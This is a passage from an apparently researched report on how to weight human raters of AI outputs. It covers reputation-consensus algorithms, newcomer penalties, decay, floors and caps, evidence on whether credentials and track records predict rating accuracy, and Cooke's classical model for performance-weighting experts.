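Making the weights less unequal can remove the second answer. If we take the square root of each weight in the example (*s* = ½), the consensus settles at 0.70 from either start. But Laureti and colleagues found that *s* = 1 was almost always more accurate in their simulations and much more resistant to severe cheating.

De Kerchove and Van Dooren, in *Reputation systems and nonnegativity*, give a condition that guarantees a single answer when weights fall in a straight line with squared distance:

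$$w_i = 1 - k\,d_i$$

The number *k* must be small enough that every rater's weight stays above zero wherever the consensus falls between the lowest and highest ratings. In the example, the consensus must lie between 0.4 and 0.8, so the largest possible squared distance is 0.16 and *k* must be below 1/0.16, or 6.25. With *k* at 6, the consensus settles at about 0.676 from either starting point.

The proof relies on the fact that each round moves the consensus in the direction that increases the sum of the squared weights. When *k* meets the condition, this sum has only one peak, so every starting point leads to it. In the seven-rater example, the original rule has the equivalent of two peaks, at 0.44 and 0.78, with a dip between them at 0.551.

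The drawback is that the rule can no longer discount any rater heavily. At 0.676, each early rater still has about 60% of a newcomer's weight. If the early raters were spammers, the filter would be of little use, and a plain average of 0.629 would be closer to their rating. De Kerchove and Van Dooren note that a larger *k* separates honest raters from dishonest ones more sharply, but the guarantee then no longer holds. The main criticism of such filters, as they acknowledge, is that the filters discriminate against "marginal" raters, who often differ from the average, and a unique answer does not solve that problem.

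In *A Robust Reputation-Based Group Ranking System and Its Resistance to Bribery*, Saúde, Boratto and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that a system of this kind has a single answer if every round shrinks the difference between any two starting points. The seven-rater example does not meet this condition, because a round near the tipping point enlarges such differences by about half.

Their own system divides raters into groups with similar tastes and calculates a separate score for each group. In the example, it could report both 0.4 and 0.8. This suits a film site, which can show different rankings to different people. But a developer who wants one reward model still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

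### Why newcomers start with less

The simplest remedy would be to start everyone with equal weight and recalculate from scratch whenever someone joins, but a rater with a bad record could then regain equal weight by opening a new account.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study this problem with a game. Players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them.

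When players cannot change their names, full cooperation can last, because everyone can see who has misbehaved and defect against them in the next round. If players can change their names freely, this threat no longer deters them, because a player can defect, collect 2 points, and return as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that they cooperate at first even though established players defect against them. A player who cheats and then takes a new name gains 1 point in the first round but loses 2 in the next, by getting −1 instead of 1. This makes cheating unprofitable for anyone likely enough to stay in the game. But honest newcomers are treated the same way. If a tenth of the players are new in each round, and newcomers cooperate with one another, this treatment loses about 9% of the points that full cooperation would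 produce.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement can do substantially better than distrusting newcomers. Even if players distrusted newcomers only when an established player had misbehaved in the previous round, a few malicious players or occasional mistakes would be enough to bring the distrust back. Friedman and Resnick conclude that distrust of newcomers is an inherent drawback of easy identity changes.

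Similarly, if accounts are free, a rater whose weight falls below the starting weight can open a new account. The harshest lasting penalty is therefore a return to the starting weight, which has to be low if bad raters are to lose much influence. Friedman and Resnick's theorem is about cooperation, not weighted averages, so it gives no figure for how low.

They consider two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which discourages people from starting over but also excludes those who would gain little from taking part. The other is an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. With standard encryption, the issuer can guarantee this without revealing anyone's real name. People who use these identifiers can achieve as much cooperation as under their real names, and newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment until they build a reputation.

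A verified credential, such as a medical licence, can also show that its holder has not registered before. A developer can then give the holder's ratings more weight from the start, even if physicians are no better at the rating task than anyone else. If the credential serves only this purpose, checking that each account belongs to a different person would work just as well and exclude far fewer people.

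Permanent identities also have a drawback under consensus scoring, because a rater whom the consensus has wrongly marked down cannot start again with a clean record.

### Decay, floors and caps

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) combines several remedies in a protocol for AI agents that vote on what to accept into a shared knowledge base. The protocol counts each agent's good and bad outcomes, and the agent's reputation is the share that are good. Both counts shrink by about 1% for every round of inactivity, so that old successes don't give an agent permanent authority.

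This decay has little effect on an absent agent's voting weight. An agent with 90 good outcomes and 10 bad ones will have about 33 and 4 after 100 rounds away, but its reputation is still 90%, and its voting weight depends on that percentage. Decay does make the reputation respond faster to new evidence. Ten bad outcomes after the agent returns would lower its reputation to 71%, compared with 82% without decay.

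A developer could make the weights themselves decay. In the seven-rater example, the early raters would then have to stay away for about 80 rounds before four newcomers starting at 0.2 could outvote them. If the early raters keep working, they keep earning new credit from a consensus they dominate.

Decay also makes scores less precise. If a rater votes every round and is right 80% of the time, their score would typically be about three points above or below 80%, however long they had worked. Johnson warns that rapid decay can hurt honest agents who take a break, while malicious ones may keep up their scores by voting often.

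The protocol also sets a minimum and a maximum weight and sorts agents into tiers. Newcomers have the minimum weight, and their contributions get extra scrutiny. They cannot use that weight at first, because they cannot vote on other agents' work until they have completed a set number of interactions and earned a high enough reputation. Until then, they depend on established agents to approve their contributions.

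Johnson tested parts of the protocol in simulations with 100 agents. Reputation weighting raised the share of accepted entries that were good from 79% to 83% when 40% of agents were honest, and from 74% to 81% when 25% were. No agents joined after the start, so the simulations provide no evidence about how the tiers treat newcomers.

The simulated system mostly graded agents by whether they agreed with the weighted majority. Johnson acknowledges that the argument that this should favour honest agents is circular, because it assumes they already hold most of the weight. Hiding votes until everyone had voted improved the results by about eight percentage points, more than reputation weighting did. This is an easy way to stop newcomers from copying votes, although they can still guess how established raters will vote.

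Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, describe a system that weights contributors of training data partly by their reputation. A new contributor starts with a reputation between 0.3 and 0.5, while an established one with a good record has between 0.7 and 0.9. They recommend a floor of 0.4 for each newcomer's first ten contributions. They expect the floor to barely affect accuracy, but this is untested because their experiments used simulated reputations and did not include the floor.

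If raters in the seven-rater example started with these reputations as their weights, the outcome would depend heavily on the exact numbers. Newcomers at 0.3 would lose to established raters anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, and newcomers at 0.5 would always win. At the floor of 0.4, newcomers would win unless the established raters were above about 0.88.

A temporary floor may also only postpone the result. Suppose the early raters start at 1, and the floor keeps each newcomer at at least 40% of an early rater's weight throughout the trial. The consensus then stays at 0.539, just below the tipping point, and falls to 0.44 when the trial ends.

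A floor on raters' weights is riskier when accounts are easy to create. Six accounts starting at 0.2, or four starting at 0.5, can overturn the three early raters, even if one person owns them all. Johnson points out that an attacker can create thousands of AI agents at almost no cost, and that their minimum weights add up. A developer who wants a high floor therefore also needs some control over who can open an account.

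A cap on weight limits the advantage of established raters. If nobody in the example may have more than twice anyone else's weight, the consensus settles at 0.691 from either starting point. Any cap below about 2.2 to 1 removes the second answer. But a cap also protects bad raters. If the three early raters were spammers, they would keep 27% of the total weight under the two-to-one cap, compared with 5% with equal starting weights and no cap.

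Johnson measured the effect of a related limit, a cap on how much reputation agents can build up. Removing the cap raised the share of accepted entries that were good by about one percentage point, but concentrated reputation among fewer agents. People can also get around a cap by spreading their influence over several accounts.

### Giving newcomers a fair test

A developer can randomly assign some items to newcomers alone. Suppose established raters are right 85% of the time and newcomers 65%. If newcomers rate 5% of the items, overall accuracy falls from 85% to 84%. The drop matters more if mistakes on some of those items do serious harm.

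Random assignment matters because newcomers who receive only easy items will look better than they are. Johnson's protocol starts newcomers on low-stakes topics, which limits the damage they can do but may reveal little about how they would handle harder ones. If items are assigned at random and newcomers average 0.8 over many items while established raters average 0.4, a developer can attribute the gap to the raters rather than the items.

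This still doesn't establish who is right, so the developer must check some of the newcomers' answers another way. After 40 checked items, the estimated accuracy of a newcomer who is right 85% of the time has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, too large to reliably distinguish them from a colleague who is right 75% of the time. After 200 items, the standard error is about 2.5 points.

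### Grading without the consensus

*Rating through Voting* (Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic, 2012) treats each possible rating of an item as a candidate in an election, rather than comparing ratings with an estimate of the final score. A candidate's credibility depends on the total weight of the raters who chose it. A rater's trustworthiness is the sum of the credibilities of the candidates they chose, and the square of this sum becomes the rater's weight in the next round.

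The method still rewards agreement. Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic define trustworthiness as how closely a rater's votes have matched "the sentiment of the community". In one of their examples, three raters choose one option and two choose another. The pair's option wins, with a credibility of 0.98 against 0.20, because those two raters had sided with the winner in every earlier election. Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic consider this the right result.

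The same feature makes the method hard to manipulate. In another example, 45 raters vote at random in six elections, then collude in the seventh and lose to 15 honest raters. Raising the trustworthiness scores to a higher power than two could make the method more robust, but Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic warn that this would marginalise more of the honest raters who match the community less well.

The method gives newcomers especially little weight, because trustworthiness is a sum over all the items a person has rated. If two raters make equally popular choices, one who has judged 100 items has 20 times the trustworthiness of one who has judged five, and 400 times the weight, because the method squares trustworthiness. In the seven-rater example, the four newcomers would win if nobody had rated anything else. But the early raters would win if they had previously agreed on just one other item,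 even though the method starts everyone with equal weight.

The developer can avoid this problem by grading raters against known outcomes. Suppose the seven raters give the same ratings to a second item, and its true score is 0.8. Each newcomer then gets a weight of 100 and each early rater 5.9, and the consensus on the first item becomes 0.783, whatever weights the raters had before. If the true score is 0.4, the weights swap and the consensus becomes 0.429.

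When outcomes aren't known, the developer can test raters on gold items, which have preset answers. But if the most experienced raters write those items, newcomers who judge differently will fail them, however much weight their ratings start with.

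## Whether degrees and titles predict good ratings

A developer who initially estimates a licensed physician's accuracy at 90% and an unlicensed newcomer's at 60% assumes that the licence predicts good ratings. Few researchers have tested that assumption on people who rate AI answers. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people with different qualifications doing similar tasks, such as making diagnoses from images, estimating quantities, making predictions or classifying texts. Qualifications that closely match the task have usually predicted better performance, while general signs of status, such as a title or a long career, have predicted little.

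### Qualifications that match the task

The largest of these tests comes from *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (Kücking, Hübner and Busch, 2025). In it, 481 health professionals in Germany looked at the same 30 photographs of leg ulcers and decided whether each showed maceration, the softening and swelling of tissue that has been wet for too long. About half had a relevant qualification, either as nurses with a certificate in wound care or as doctors who had specialised or were training in dermatology. This group was right 85.0% of the time, and the others were right 73.2% of the time.

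People with more than five years of experience also did better than those with less, by 80.4% to 73.1%. But once Kücking and colleagues adjusted for qualifications, self-confidence, age and other traits, neither extra years nor ever having focused on wound care made a detectable difference. The qualification was still associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points, and each extra point of self-confidence on a ten-point scale with another 1.5.

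Under the log-odds rule, accuracies of 85% for qualified people and 73.2% for unqualified people give weights of 1.73 and 1.00, so a qualified person's vote should count about 1.7 times as much. The starting estimates of 90% and 60% would have made it count 5.4 times as much. If five unqualified people made their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them would be right about 88% of the time, slightly more often than one qualified person. The real gain from combining votes would be smaller, because people tend to misjudge the same difficult images.

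The researchers' answer key may have favoured the certified nurses. A certified wound expert chose 110 images in which maceration was clearly present or absent. Five more people with the same kind of certificate judged them, and the researchers took the final 30 from the images on which all five agreed. The study therefore measured how well participants matched certificate holders on clear cases. If the certificate course taught a mistaken rule, people who had learned it would have scored well for applying it. The study also can't show whether the training improves diagnosis or better diagnosticians seek it out, but a developer choosing raters doesn't need to know which.

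Specialist knowledge makes a bigger difference on harder questions. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this with *GPQA*, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. People with similar training in other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have given 25%. Both groups were highly educated, so the advantage came from the subject of the degree rather than its level. The gap is probably wider than on ordinary questions, because the question writers wanted questions that outsiders would get wrong.

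AI models have since overtaken the specialists on these questions. A doctorate in the right subject may still show who can best check a difficult answer, but the developer now also has to ask whether that person is more reliable than the model they are checking.

### Reputation, titles and years in the field

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether experts can tell which of their colleagues will be accurate. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people who worked on subjects such as public health, quarantine and weeds. After brief introductions, participants privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and everyone else to answer factual questions about the workshop's topic. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed their answers, and answered again.

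People largely agreed about who the experts were. Across the workshops, the correlation between people's scores for themselves and their colleagues' scores for them was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. The agreement was strong even where most participants knew each other only from a one-minute introduction. In every workshop, people with more years of experience got higher scores from their colleagues. Publications and degrees had a less consistent effect.

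Burgman and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between a person's standing and their accuracy in any of the workshops, either before or after the discussion. But each workshop had only 13 to 25 people. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and one group of that size just missed the threshold. Most of the correlations also pointed towards higher-status people being more accurate. If we average them, giving larger groups more weight, we get about 0.18 in that direction in both rounds. Standing would then account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy, so it may help a little in predicting accuracy, but much less than the participants expected.

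The average of a group's answers was usually at least as accurate as the answers of its most highly regarded member. But this comparison favours the group, because it uses the group's answers from after the discussion and the individual's from before it, and discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop.

In a later study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), 76 people predicted 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as wind speed at one reef and the density of starfish at another. For each, they gave a best estimate and a range, which the researchers adjusted so that it should contain the true value 80% of the time. The researchers could later check the predictions for 13 of the measurements.

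The 54 participants who had published at least one paper or technical report gave better-calibrated ranges than the 22 who had not. The median difference was about 15 percentage points, or two of the 13 outcomes. This is weak support for credentials, because people with many publications did no better than people with few. Hemming and colleagues also compared participants on about ten traits, so one such difference could easily arise by chance. They found no clear advantage for people titled professor or doctor, for university or government employees, or for those who had given expert advice on the reef before. Years of experience in a subject did not predict accuracy on questions about it.

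The researchers also asked participants to recommend other experts, and participants named men 85 times and women 37 times. Yet the median man's ranges contained the true value 61% of the time, and the median woman's 81%, very close to the target, partly because women gave somewhat wider ranges. The imbalance in recommendations may reflect how many men work in the field, which the researchers did not know. But peers had not recommended the most accurate and best-calibrated participants, so a developer who recruited raters only through recommendations could miss some of the best.

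### General degrees

A university degree is easy to check, but it may have little to do with the work of rating. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, asked 25 people to predict whether 25 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. A rater does something similar when judging whether an AI system's scientific claim is sound. The participants were mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology. Their average prediction was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings.

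Participants' accuracy was not related to their highest degree or their number of publications. But participants were more accurate if they had taken more statistics courses (a correlation of 0.40), done well on a short numeracy test, or pre-registered a study of their own, meaning they had recorded its plan in advance. A statistics course is also a credential, but it is narrower than a doctorate and more relevant to the task.

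Wintle and colleagues call these findings exploratory. They tested many traits on only 25 people, so some of the relationships may be due to chance, and a modest effect of education could have gone undetected. All 25 participants had degrees, nearly all in related subjects: nine had doctorates, nine had master's degrees and seven had undergraduate degrees. The study therefore doesn't show how they would compare with people who had never studied the field. Mark Burgman and Fiona Fidler worked on this study and on both studies of reputation and experience, which used similar procedures, so the three are not fully independent.

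A larger study compared people with and without degrees on a task more like ordinary data labelling. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, recruited 165 people in the United States through an online platform. Each person used a codebook of definitions and rules to answer a yes-or-no question about each of 20 political texts, such as whether it was about taxes. The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, had classified the same texts, and they scored each recruit by how often that person agreed with them.

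Recruits with at least a bachelor's degree agreed with the PhD students about 5 percentage points more often than the others did. After the researchers accounted for which task each person had done and for traits such as political knowledge, the difference fell to about 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. That estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from a disadvantage of about 4 points to an advantage of about 11, so a useful effect remains possible. The score also measures agreement with three people, who may be wrong.

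Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five specialists with doctorates whose work matched the topics of two of the tasks. On those tasks, each specialist classified ten texts on which 13 AI models had largely agreed and ten on which the models had disagreed most.

| How often two people gave the same answer | Texts on which the models agreed | Texts on which the models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
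| Two PhD students | 93% | 60% |
| A specialist and a PhD student | 90% | 56% |
| A specialist and an online recruit | 68% | 66% |
| Two online recruits | 60% | 66% |

On the clear texts, the PhD students agreed with the specialists almost as often as the specialists agreed with one another, so a doctorate in the exact subject added little. The AI models did about as well as the students. The online recruits did much worse, but this may have been due more to a lack of care than a lack of education, since the students were working on their own study and the recruits were doing a paid survey. On the contested texts, the specialists disagreed with one another as much as everyone else did.

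Better instructions made a bigger difference. For one task, on whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the PhD students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had classified the same texts before, which may have helped. But agreement also rose among the online recruits, from 0.05 to 0.36, even though different people used each version. Only 10 recruits used the old version and 12 the new one, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

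Degree holders can also differ greatly in how consistently they rate. In a very small experiment, Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave a reasoning test to ten raters of AI answers, all of whom had degrees. The higher scorers repeated 92% of their judgements when they rated the same answers again, and the lower scorers only 45%.

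### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Raters of AI systems often judge answers that no outside test can mark right or wrong. Jafari, Rust and colleagues studied such a case with three certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Four AI models each answered 90 invented messages about mental health, ranging from attention disorders to suicide. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and comparing practice ratings. Each then rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written each answer.

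The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of all the variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{V_{\text{answers}} + V_{\text{raters}} + V_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here *V* is variance. The term for raters measures steady differences in strictness, and the last term covers everything else, including carelessness and disagreements about particular answers. The ICC would be 1 if the psychiatrists agreed on every score and the answers differed, and 0 if the scores depended only on who was rating and on chance. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

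The ICC was 0.27 overall. It ranged from 0.09 for "boundaries" (how clearly an answer conveyed the limits of what an AI system can do) to 0.30 for active listening. The two scales for potential harm were 0.16 and 0.19. These figures are low partly because the answers were similar in quality. A typical rating was about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average for that answer, but when most answers are about equally good, small disagreements make up most of the variation.

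Averaging over more raters makes the result more stable. With *k* raters, the ICC of the average is

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

For three psychiatrists this gives 0.52 overall and 0.22 for boundaries. A developer would need about eight psychiatrists to reach 0.75 overall and about 32 to reach it for boundaries, if the new ones disagreed as much as these three did. The average would then reliably measure what such psychiatrists think as a group, but it could still be wrong, or match nobody's idea of a good answer.

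Jafari and colleagues stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes are most dangerous. On a five-point scale, the psychiatrists' ratings differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts and 0.57 points for self-harm. Answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations divided them just as much as those about suicide. Disagreement was lowest, at 0.46 points, for answers about attention disorders. The gap between suicide and attention disorders is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points.

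Some of the psychiatrists also scored consistently higher than others. Rater A, the most lenient, gave an average score of 4.19, and Rater C, the strictest, gave 3.64. When A and C differed on an item, A gave the higher score about three and a half times as often as C did. They differed most on boundaries, where C gave 92% of answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that A scored 4 for boundaries, C gave 163 a 2.

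### Bad ratings or different standards

In interviews after the rating, C said that an answer earned a high mark for boundaries only if it told the user they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both rules are reasonable, and C applied the stricter one very consistently, whereas a careless rater's scores would have been much more scattered.

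Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different clinical philosophies and that further discussion could not have reconciled them. Psychiatrist A's first concern was whether an answer could hurt someone, while B put more weight on whether it would lead a person to seek help, and C on whether it suited people from different cultures. The researchers argue that settling these disputes would have required someone to give up a defensible view, and that longer training might have produced conformity instead of independent judgement.

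That seems too pessimistic about boundaries. A developer could decide that every answer must say it comes from an AI, or that none needs to, and write that into the instructions. The hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that raters can apply a rule they would not have chosen themselves. The developer would then choose the rule openly instead of leaving the choice to whichever psychiatrist it hired.

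Some of the other disagreements may be about facts. B marked down cold or generic answers because a person in distress might close the chat and never try again. Researchers could study how often that happens by following users over time. Psychiatrists have little to go on when they read a single answer from an AI system to someone they have never met. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Clinicians disagree even when they see patients in person. In trials of the fifth edition of psychiatry's main diagnostic manual, their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

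Other results look more like measurement problems. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between the two. The paper also describes the harm scales in contradictory ways, with 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another. C gave the highest scores on both scales, which the researchers take to mean that C saw the most harm. That would fit C's strictness elsewhere, but under the other description, the scores would mean that C saw the least harm.

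The psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so we can't tell how consistent each of them was. If psychiatrist A would give the same answer a 4 one week and a 2 the next, some of the apparent disagreement between psychiatrists would be ordinary inconsistency. The interviews cannot rule this out, because people can explain their principles coherently even after applying them unevenly. The ratings for boundaries are strong evidence of different standards, but for the other qualities, the study cannot separate different standards from inconsistency and unclear scales.

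The study also had no comparison group of people without psychiatric training, so it is not evidence that a licence is useless. Laypeople might have missed dangerous advice that all three psychiatrists would have caught. The researchers deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks, so three who had trained and worked together might have agreed more.

### Which credentials to use

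The evidence for credentials is strongest when a task has a right answer and the qualification covers the knowledge needed to find it. A developer who wants raters to check chemistry answers has good reason to ask for a chemistry degree, but much less reason to accept a doctorate regardless of subject. A narrower qualification, such as a certificate in wound care, probably predicts good ratings in its area better than a general medical title or years on the ward. For judging research, training in statistics may matter more than a long list of publications.

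When raters apply written rules to ordinary texts, a developer will probably gain more from improving the rules than from requiring a degree. A degree requirement might still help a little, because the only direct estimate is too imprecise to rule that out. The evidence is weakest for giving one qualified rater more weight than another because of seniority or reputation, and neither justifies letting one person settle every dispute.

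A developer could ask psychiatrists to check what an answer about depression says about a drug's side effects, but treat their views on the answer's tone as one profession's opinion and record disagreements instead of averaging them. A psychiatrist's licence is relevant to both, but only their judgments about side effects can be checked against an outside standard.

Even people with the same well-matched qualification differ widely in accuracy. In the wound study, qualifications, experience, self-confidence and the other traits together explained only 24% of the variation in accuracy. Some of the rest was luck, since each person judged only 30 images. A developer would have to test the same people again to find out how much of the rest was lasting skill.

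## Whether past performance predicts future ratings

A track record helps a developer only if people who did well in the past tend to keep doing well. Researchers have mostly tested this on people who estimate quantities, predict events or enter competitions, because those tasks eventually produce a right answer. In these studies, past performance usually predicts future performance, but less well than early comparisons suggested, and old results may predict very little.

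### Cooke's classical model

Governments sometimes ask experts to estimate quantities that nobody has measured, such as how much an ice sheet will add to sea levels. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, a widely used method of weighting the experts' answers.

The study team starts with calibration questions, usually between eight and fifteen. These come from the experts' own field, and the team knows the answers or will learn them during the study, but the experts do not (Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2017, *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*). For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45%, between the middle and high values 45%, and above the high value 5%.

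The team then scores each expert's statistical accuracy, which measures how well the true answers fit those percentages. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the formula:

$$I(s,p)=\sum_k s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k},\qquad \text{statistical accuracy}=\Pr\left(\chi^2_3>2n\,I(s,p)\right)$$

Here *p* is the list of expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), *s* is the list of observed shares, and *n* is the number of questions. The score is roughly the probability that an expert whose ranges were exactly right would fit this badly by chance. With only ten questions the approximation is crude, and Nane and Cooke say it can detect only large differences between experts.

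Suppose two experts each answer ten questions by giving a range and a middle value. The truth always falls within expert A's range, five times below the middle value and five times above it, and A scores 0.55. The truth falls below expert B's range three times and above it twice. If the other five true values are split two and three around B's middle values, B scores 0.014.

The other score, informativeness, is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. According to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. If A scores 1 for informativeness and B scores 2, the products are 0.55 and 0.028. A still gets 95% of the weight because B's narrower ranges miss the truth so often.

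Most studies also set a cutoff and give no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below it. The team picks the cutoff that gives the weighted panel the best combined score on the calibration questions. It then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions on the questions it wants answered.

### The World Health Organization's food panels

In 2013 and 2014 the World Health Organization used the method to estimate how much disease people in each part of the world catch from food, and from which foods. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that 72 experts served on 134 overlapping panels. One calibration question asked for the average blood lead level that a United Nations review had reported for children in Nigeria.

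Only four of the 72 experts (6%) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, compared with 29% of experts in other studies. Aspinall and colleagues attribute this partly to remote interviews and newly trained interviewers. Experts who gave narrower ranges tended to be less accurate (rank correlation −0.40), so weighting experts by how certain they sounded would have favoured the less accurate ones.

Averaging all experts equally fixed the accuracy but made the answers vague. Informativeness averaged 1.56 for individual experts, 0.51 for equally weighted panels and 1.14 for performance-weighted panels. Compared with equal weighting, performance weighting lost a little accuracy but had a better combined score in 69% of the 112 panels with distinct members. Many experts sat on several panels, so this is much weaker evidence than 112 separate studies.

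The comparison also used the same questions that had set the weights. Hoffmann and colleagues report that experts could not look anything up for these calibration questions but could consult any source for the real ones. An expert with a poor memory and excellent research habits would have received too little weight. A developer could make the same mistake by testing raters under conditions that differ from their normal work.

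### Whether the weights help on new questions

In an early comparison, Cooke's method scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison measured performance with the method's own formula and tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, had already asked how the method performed on other questions, and Cooke (2008) replied that this was the most important issue Clemen had raised.

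Researchers can rarely check the experts' estimates in the actual study, because nobody has measured the quantities involved. So they use some of the calibration questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test those weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews earlier tests, including a large one by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, and adds 33 newer studies. Cooke and colleagues later expanded this set to 49 studies.

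| Test | How the researchers split the questions | Performance weights did better |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | Leave out one at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke's test of large studies | Half and half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | 42 of 49 studies |

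If performance weights were no better than equal ones, they would win 26 or more times in 33 only about once in a thousand. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng got less consistent results when they left out one question at a time. They found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

Colson and Cooke argue that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is unfair to them, and illustrate this with a coin. One expert says it has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, the two get equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. If the researcher leaves out one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. The researcher then tests this forecast on the missing tail,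 which it gives only a 32% chance. The reverse happens when the researcher leaves out a head.

The bias is real, but the example also shows how much one question can change the weights. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and seven of them went from no weight to all of it, depending on the questions.

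The gains also shrink on new questions. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the weighted panels' combined score was typically 3.4 times that of the equally weighted panels on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on new ones. The ratio on new questions ranged from 0.44 to 7.5 across studies. It tended to be higher when the panel included at least one very accurate expert, but the number of experts made no clear difference.

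The weighted panels won by giving narrower ranges. Their statistical accuracy on new questions was lower, averaging 0.43 across the 49 studies against 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss, since a perfectly accurate panel would average 0.5. But someone mainly concerned with avoiding surprises might prefer the equally weighted panel. Cross-validation addresses the objection about reusing questions, but the win counts still depend on the method's own formula.

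Other measures also favour performance weights. Eggstaff and colleagues found that the weighted panel's middle value was closer to the truth in 74% of their test predictions. Cooke and colleagues found that simply averaging experts' middle values produced errors typically 65% larger than those of the weighted panels, but most of that difference came from how they combined the answers. When they averaged the full probability distributions with equal weights, the errors were only about 13% larger than with performance weights. This comparison appears to reuse the questions that set the weights.

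The cutoff may be part of the problem. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts with 20 calibration questions and measured their forecast error with a standard score. With the optimised cutoff, one or two experts got almost all the weight, and the panel did little or no better on new questions than an equally weighted one. Without the cutoff, errors were 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights. These results are another reason to cap a strong rater's influence.

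*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weighting to groups of language models. Equal averaging and majority voting were competitive with it when all the models were strong. Weighting had a clearer advantage when the group included unreliable models. A developer who has already screened raters carefully may therefore gain less from it.

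### How long skill lasts

Differences in past scores might come from luck instead of skill. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers to each question among a panel's members, so that each imaginary expert had a mix of the panel's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each study. If the real experts differed only by chance, the real panels should have scored much like the shuffled ones. But the real panels' average statistical accuracy was above the median of the shuffled panels in 42 of 49 studies. It was in the top 5% in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

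The test shows that some people did consistently better across a set of questions, but not that they would do better next year. An expert who was tired throughout the interview would also have done consistently badly.

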